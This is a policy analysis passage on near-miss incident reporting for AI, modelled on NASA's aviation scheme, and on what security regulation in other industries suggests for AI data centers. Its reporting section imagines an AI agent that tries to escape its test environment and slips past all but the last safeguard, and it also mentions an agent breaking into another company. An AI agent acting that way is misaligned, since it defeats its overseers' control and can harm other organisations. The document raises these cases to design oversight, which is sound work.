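On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out warnings. The FAA generally does not penalize someone for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within 10 days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

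NIST could collect incident reports on AI, as NASA does for aviation, because it too understands the technology and cannot fine anyone. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment and gets past every safeguard except the last. The developer could tell NIST, which would remove the company's name and warn others that the earlier safeguards had failed. If several developers reported the same weakness, NIST could add a control for it to a data center overlay before an agent escaped.

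NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among industry, researchers and governments. Near misses fit better under information sharing. A legal duty to report every blocked attempt could overwhelm the agency with trivial reports, and companies might monitor less closely to have fewer attempts to report.

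The anonymity that helps the aviation scheme work would be hard to copy. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so removing a name from a report usually hides who made the mistake. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual cluster could identify its owner. NIST could combine several reports before publishing anything, though that would delay the warnings.

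Pilots can also have a penalty waived in return for reporting, but NIST has no penalties to waive. AI developers are more worried about lawsuits, bad publicity and leaks. Congress could keep near-miss reports out of court and exempt them from public records requests, as it did for CIRCIA reports. It could also let individual engineers report near misses directly, as pilots do, without first needing approval from their company's lawyers.

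NIST also could not use the reports to measure how often agents nearly escape, because a rise from 50 reports to 500 might mean either that agents had become more dangerous or that companies had improved their monitoring.

Aviation combines confidential reports with mandatory ones. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names. An AI scheme would need a similar exception. Otherwise a developer whose agent had broken into another company could send NIST a confidential report and tell nobody else.

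## What have security rules in other industries achieved?

Federal agencies have no general power to make AI developers report near misses or protect their model checkpoints. For years, they have had similar powers over nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health care companies and electric utilities. Inspectors in these industries have found many weaknesses and made companies fix them. There is much less evidence that the rules prevent attacks.

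### How RAND compared the rules

In a 2025 RAND report, Mitch and colleagues looked at how other industries enforce security standards and what AI could learn from them. They say they studied seven sets of US rules but list eight, covering nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, classified information, defense contractors and cloud services. They also reviewed earlier research and, between January and March 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

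Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies, and some officials did not want to talk while a new administration was taking over. A bigger limitation is that companies publish little about how well their security works, so Mitch and colleagues could not say which rules give the best protection. Their evidence is mostly about what gets companies to comply.

They conclude that a set of rules needs four elements:

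- **Leadership and capacity.** Someone needs the legal authority, staff and expertise to run it.
- **Security requirements.** Companies need to know what they must protect and how well.
- **Verification.** Someone other than the company has to check.
- **Enforcement.** Companies that fail must lose something, such as money, a license or their reputation.

Requirements can be prescriptive or outcome-based. "Two people must approve every copy of the weights" is a prescriptive rule that an assessor can easily check. "Prevent foreign intelligence services from copying the weights" is outcome-based. The company can choose its methods, but the assessor must judge whether they are good enough. Prescriptive rules can encourage companies to comply without improving their security, while outcome-based rules give them more room to underinvest.

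Nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health care differ most in how many organizations each inspector has to cover.

| | Nuclear plants | Chemical facilities | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered sites or organizations | 55 | About 3,200 | More than 1 million |
| Inspectors or investigators | 24 for cybersecurity | About 100 | 60 at the lowest point |
| Sites or organizations for each | About 2 | About 32 | About 17,000 |
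| Type of requirement | 147 controls | 18 outcomes | A mixture, with much left to the organization |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fewer inspections | Expired in July 2023 | In force |

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required power plants to protect their digital systems against cyberattacks since 2009. Each plant needs an approved plan, and all but one of the 55 plants used a template from the industry's trade association, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC requests documents about four months before an inspection, and two inspectors then spend about 35 hours each at the plant.

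Cybersecurity inspections at nuclear plants usually find problems. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 26 of these inspections in 2025. They produced 41 findings, about two-thirds of all security findings at nuclear plants that year. Nearly all of the year's security findings were of very low significance. The NRC can fine a plant or suspend its license. Suspension is a much stronger threat, because a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million in revenue for each day it is shut down.

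The inspector general called the inspection program "robust", but based this on the program's guidance, training and staffing, and did not test how well the plants would withstand hackers. The audit also found that inspectors and plants interpreted the controls differently because the NRC had not explained clearly enough how to evaluate them. NIST could easily have the same problem, since its draft for AI data centers is much vaguer than the nuclear controls. Inexperience was another weakness, as eight of the 24 inspectors had been doing the job for less than a year.

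Mock attacks on the plants give better evidence of how well they are protected. A team with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, while the plant's guards try to stop it. By 1998, 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). The NRC tightened its requirements after the September 11 attacks, and in 2005 Congress required a test at least every three years. In 2025, the guards succeeded in 30 of 33 exercises, failed in two and had a marginal result in one.

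The tests changed over this period, so the results are not strictly comparable. But the improvement is large, and even Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the NRC, calls it significant. It is the clearest case in any of these industries of rules improving security itself. The tests measured whether the guards could stop an attack, which a review of paperwork cannot show.

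The NRC is now reducing these checks. In April 2026, its commissioners approved cybersecurity inspections every three years instead of every two, which will cut the yearly number from 27 to 19. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will watch exercises that the plants run themselves after the current round of mock attacks ends in 2028. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* argues that the agency can meet the same goals with about half the resources. Lyman objects that a plant running its own test has many ways to make sure its guards win. The worry is reasonable because the NRC used to choose the attack scenarios and supply the attackers.

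### Chemical facilities

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began in 2007 and applied to facilities with chemicals that terrorists could steal or release. CISA designated about 7% of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). These facilities had to meet 18 standards on subjects such as perimeter security and cybersecurity. Each facility chose its own measures and wrote a plan. CISA approved the plan and was then supposed to check it every two years.

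Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* put the number of inspectors at roughly 100, so each would have had to make about 16 inspections a year. The inspectors found problems such as unmonitored alarms and missing background checks. CISA also checked about 500,000 people who had or wanted access to the facilities against the government's terrorist watchlist, and found 13 matches. This vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. That is cheap if the vetting prevented even one attack, but being on the list does not prove that someone was planning one.

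Congress had given the program an expiry date and extended it four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, 3E reported, but the Senate left for its summer break without voting. When the program expired, CISA lost its power to inspect facilities or order them to fix anything. Four months later, CISA estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better protection.

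Comparing the same facilities before and after the rules lapsed could have shown how much the rules had achieved, but CISA never assessed the effects, and GAO found the old inspection data too unreliable to use.

Voluntary help has not replaced the program. CISA offers free assessments and training, but the staff supporting the chemical industry fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and the agency stopped most of its visits. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. They also cannot check the watchlist themselves. GAO recommended a voluntary vetting scheme, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected it.

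AI developers that want to screen employees for ties to foreign intelligence services also need information that only the government has. A law on AI data centers could include this screening, but if the law had an expiry date, one stalled vote in Congress could end both the screening and the inspections. Leaving out the date would avoid that risk but give Congress less reason to revisit the law as the technology changed.

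### Health care

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects patients' records. In the early years, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. When it audited 207 of them in 2016 and 2017, only 14% of the health care providers and insurers had largely met the requirement to analyze the risks to their electronic records.

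The department has never had enough staff to check compliance properly. Mitch and colleagues report that its investigative staff shrank by 30% from 2010 to 2023, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. In 2024, its inspector general found that the audits had covered only 8 of HIPAA's 180 requirements. None of the eight concerned physical or technical safeguards, so a hospital could have passed without encrypting its data or locking its server room.

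The penalties under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, look small beside the breaches. In 2018, the insurer Anthem paid the Department of Health and Human Services $16 million over the theft of almost 79 million people's records, or about 20 cents per person. It was the largest HIPAA settlement at the time. The department also lists every breach that affects at least 500 people on a web page widely called the "wall of shame". Being listed there may worry a local hospital more than a company that patients have never heard of.

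One of those companies was Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims. In February 2024, criminals broke in through a remote access system that lacked multifactor authentication and took data on about 190 million people. The HIPAA security rule did not specifically require multifactor authentication, which had been a standard recommendation for years. Flexible rules can let companies skip basic protections if nobody reviews their choices.

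### The electric grid

The rules for the electric grid are the closest model for a joint effort on AI data centers, because the industry writes them and the government enforces them. Utilities set up what became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) after a 1965 blackout cut off power to 30 million people. Its standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies did not fully follow them, according to Mitch and colleagues. After a much larger blackout in 2003, NERC asked for legal powers, and Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005.

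NERC drafts a security standard with experts from the industry, and utilities and other interested groups vote on it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves the standard or sends it back. FERC cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem. Once FERC approves a standard, NERC and its regional partners audit the utilities and can fine them.

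FERC's power to order new standards has made a big difference. In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation in Metcalf, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. FERC ordered a physical security standard in March 2014 and gave NERC 90 days to submit it. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. A supply chain standard took much longer. FERC ordered it in July 2016, but utilities did not have to comply until October 2020. If a rule on AI accelerators took four years, it could take effect after operators had replaced the chips it was written for.

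The fines can be large. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 security violations at an unnamed utility, which news reports identified as Duke Energy. But industry involvement can weaken the requirements. A 2019 GAO review found that the grid's standards did not fully cover the practices in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

For AI, NIST could draft the technical standards with industry, and a regulator with a role like FERC's could approve them and order changes. NIST would need to keep the final say over the draft, because a voting system like the one utilities use would let a few large companies block demanding requirements. Giving a regulator this role would require a new law.

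### Do companies that comply have fewer breaches?

Some evidence suggests that security rules help prevent breaches. The UK government says that organizations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The scheme covers five basic protections, including firewalls and software updates. Part of the difference probably arises because careful companies are more likely both to get certified and to avoid breaches for other reasons.

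Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson's *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018) compared hospitals that had declared they met federal standards for electronic records, which include some security requirements, with similar hospitals that had not. The hospitals that declared compliance had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not keep improving the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose and then fell. Declaring compliance made no detectable difference to breaches by malicious insiders, who are among the main threats to model weights.

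Pressure from regulators may make security spending less effective. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson found that health care organizations that invested in security before they had a breach had fewer security failures, but the benefit was smaller when the investment followed outside pressure. A company that buys a product to satisfy an auditor may put less effort into using it well.

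Sensible safeguards don't always reduce data losses. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no drop in publicized data losses at hospitals that used encryption, and losses from internal fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption does little to stop fraud by employees who have permission to read the data.

Evidence from the payment card industry doesn't clearly show that complying with its security standard prevents breaches. Verizon, which investigates breaches for other companies, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had examined over ten years fully complied with the standard when they were breached. But an investigator who already knows about a breach can usually find a broken rule. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from it that November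 and December. Mitch and colleagues also cite tests in which approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so some companies got certificates despite serious weaknesses.

Basic requirements probably prevent some ordinary attacks, especially when someone tests whether the safeguards work. None of these studies measured protection against a foreign intelligence service, and successful spying might never appear in the data.

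### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues use their cases to design four possible approaches to AI security.

In the first, Congress would require developers to meet security standards, enforced by an expanded version of NIST's AI center, then called CAISI. The strictness of the rules would depend on how much computing was used to train a model. Above 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need a plan to withstand state attackers, regular inspections and government testers who try to break in. Fines for critical failures would start at $10 million, perhaps with another $5 million for each day the problem continued, and the regulator could halt training. The report suggests capping the fines at, for example, 2% of annual revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the cap would be $200 million, equal to the shortfall on the $300 million safeguard in the earlier example. A fine alone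 would therefore persuade the company only if it was almost certain to receive the maximum. The company would probably worry more about a halt to training.

The second approach would extend FedRAMP to the developers of models that agencies use. The required protection would depend on how sensitive the government's data is, from roughly SL3 for personnel records to SL5 for secret and top secret material. Since no commercial AI data center is close to SL5, the government might have no authorized supplier for its most sensitive work.

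In the third, an industry consortium would write the standards, send in outside auditors and publish which models had passed. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. In the fourth, companies would regulate themselves while the government helped with standards, intelligence, staff vetting and security tests.

The table gives RAND's ratings, with its third measure turned around so that "high" means a heavy burden.

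| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

The compliance ratings have the most evidence behind them. Not all utilities followed voluntary standards, and audits found widespread failures among hospitals and defense contractors that had assessed themselves. But the hospitals were under a mandatory rule, so a mandate does not guarantee high compliance. The top rating therefore depends on Congress paying for enough inspectors.

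Mitch and colleagues based their security ratings mostly on judgement because they had too little data to compare how well the existing rules protect anyone. They reason that a mandatory system can set stricter requirements because companies cannot leave it. That is plausible, but they also acknowledge that an industry body might know better which safeguards are worth the money.

The burden ratings rest partly on evidence that small defense contractors struggle with the cost of compliance. Nobody has measured that cost for a frontier developer. Elsewhere, this report rates the burden of industry certification as "moderate".

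Other experts have also expressed limited optimism. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 specialists to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. Their answers are also opinion, and date from early 2025.

### How well these lessons fit AI

The small number of frontier developers makes inspection much easier than in health care. With as many cybersecurity inspectors per site as the NRC has, the government would need about 22 to inspect 50 large AI data centers. At NIST's cost of roughly $440,000 per cybersecurity position, they would cost less than $10 million a year. The government might have to pay more to compete with AI companies for staff, but even three times that amount would be small compared with the cost of one data center. The companies can also afford to comply. Mitch and colleagues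 think the small number of firms could allow closer contact and more tailored oversight than in other industries.

A small industry also has disadvantages. Inspectors might look for their next job at one of the few companies they inspect, and the government may hesitate to halt training at a company whose models it relies on.

The pace of technological change is a bigger problem. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) write in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* that AI progress is outpacing policy and regulatory cycles. The template behind most nuclear cybersecurity plans dates from 2010, which is tolerable for a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI data center may replace its accelerators after a few years. Congress could put the required security outcomes in law and let the regulator update the detailed controls every year, as long as someone checked each company's plan.

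The other industries give the least guidance on attacks by foreign states. Under NRC's *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts*, companies do not have to design a reactor to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". An older rule with the same exclusion, NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, was issued in 1967 after an opponent of a planned Florida plant argued that the plant should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. Plants must still defend against saboteurs and hackers up to a threat level that the NRC defines, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that.

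Dividing responsibility this way makes sense for missiles, which the military can try to stop before they reach a plant. A foreign spy who copies model weights may work through the company's own network or employees, where the military cannot step in. An exclusion like the NRC's would therefore leave out one of the main reasons to protect an AI data center. But the government could still define the attacker each facility must withstand, and provide the help companies cannot get elsewhere.

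It could also copy the mock attacks. Mitch and colleagues describe a CISA team that spent about eight months testing a federal agency's defenses by imitating state hackers, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three months. Government testers can also draw on classified intelligence about how foreign states attack. Developers may not want officials inside their networks, so the researchers suggest starting with exercises in which the company's own security team watches the attack and responds to it. But CISA lost some of its testers to cuts in early 2025, and the military's teams are already in high demand.
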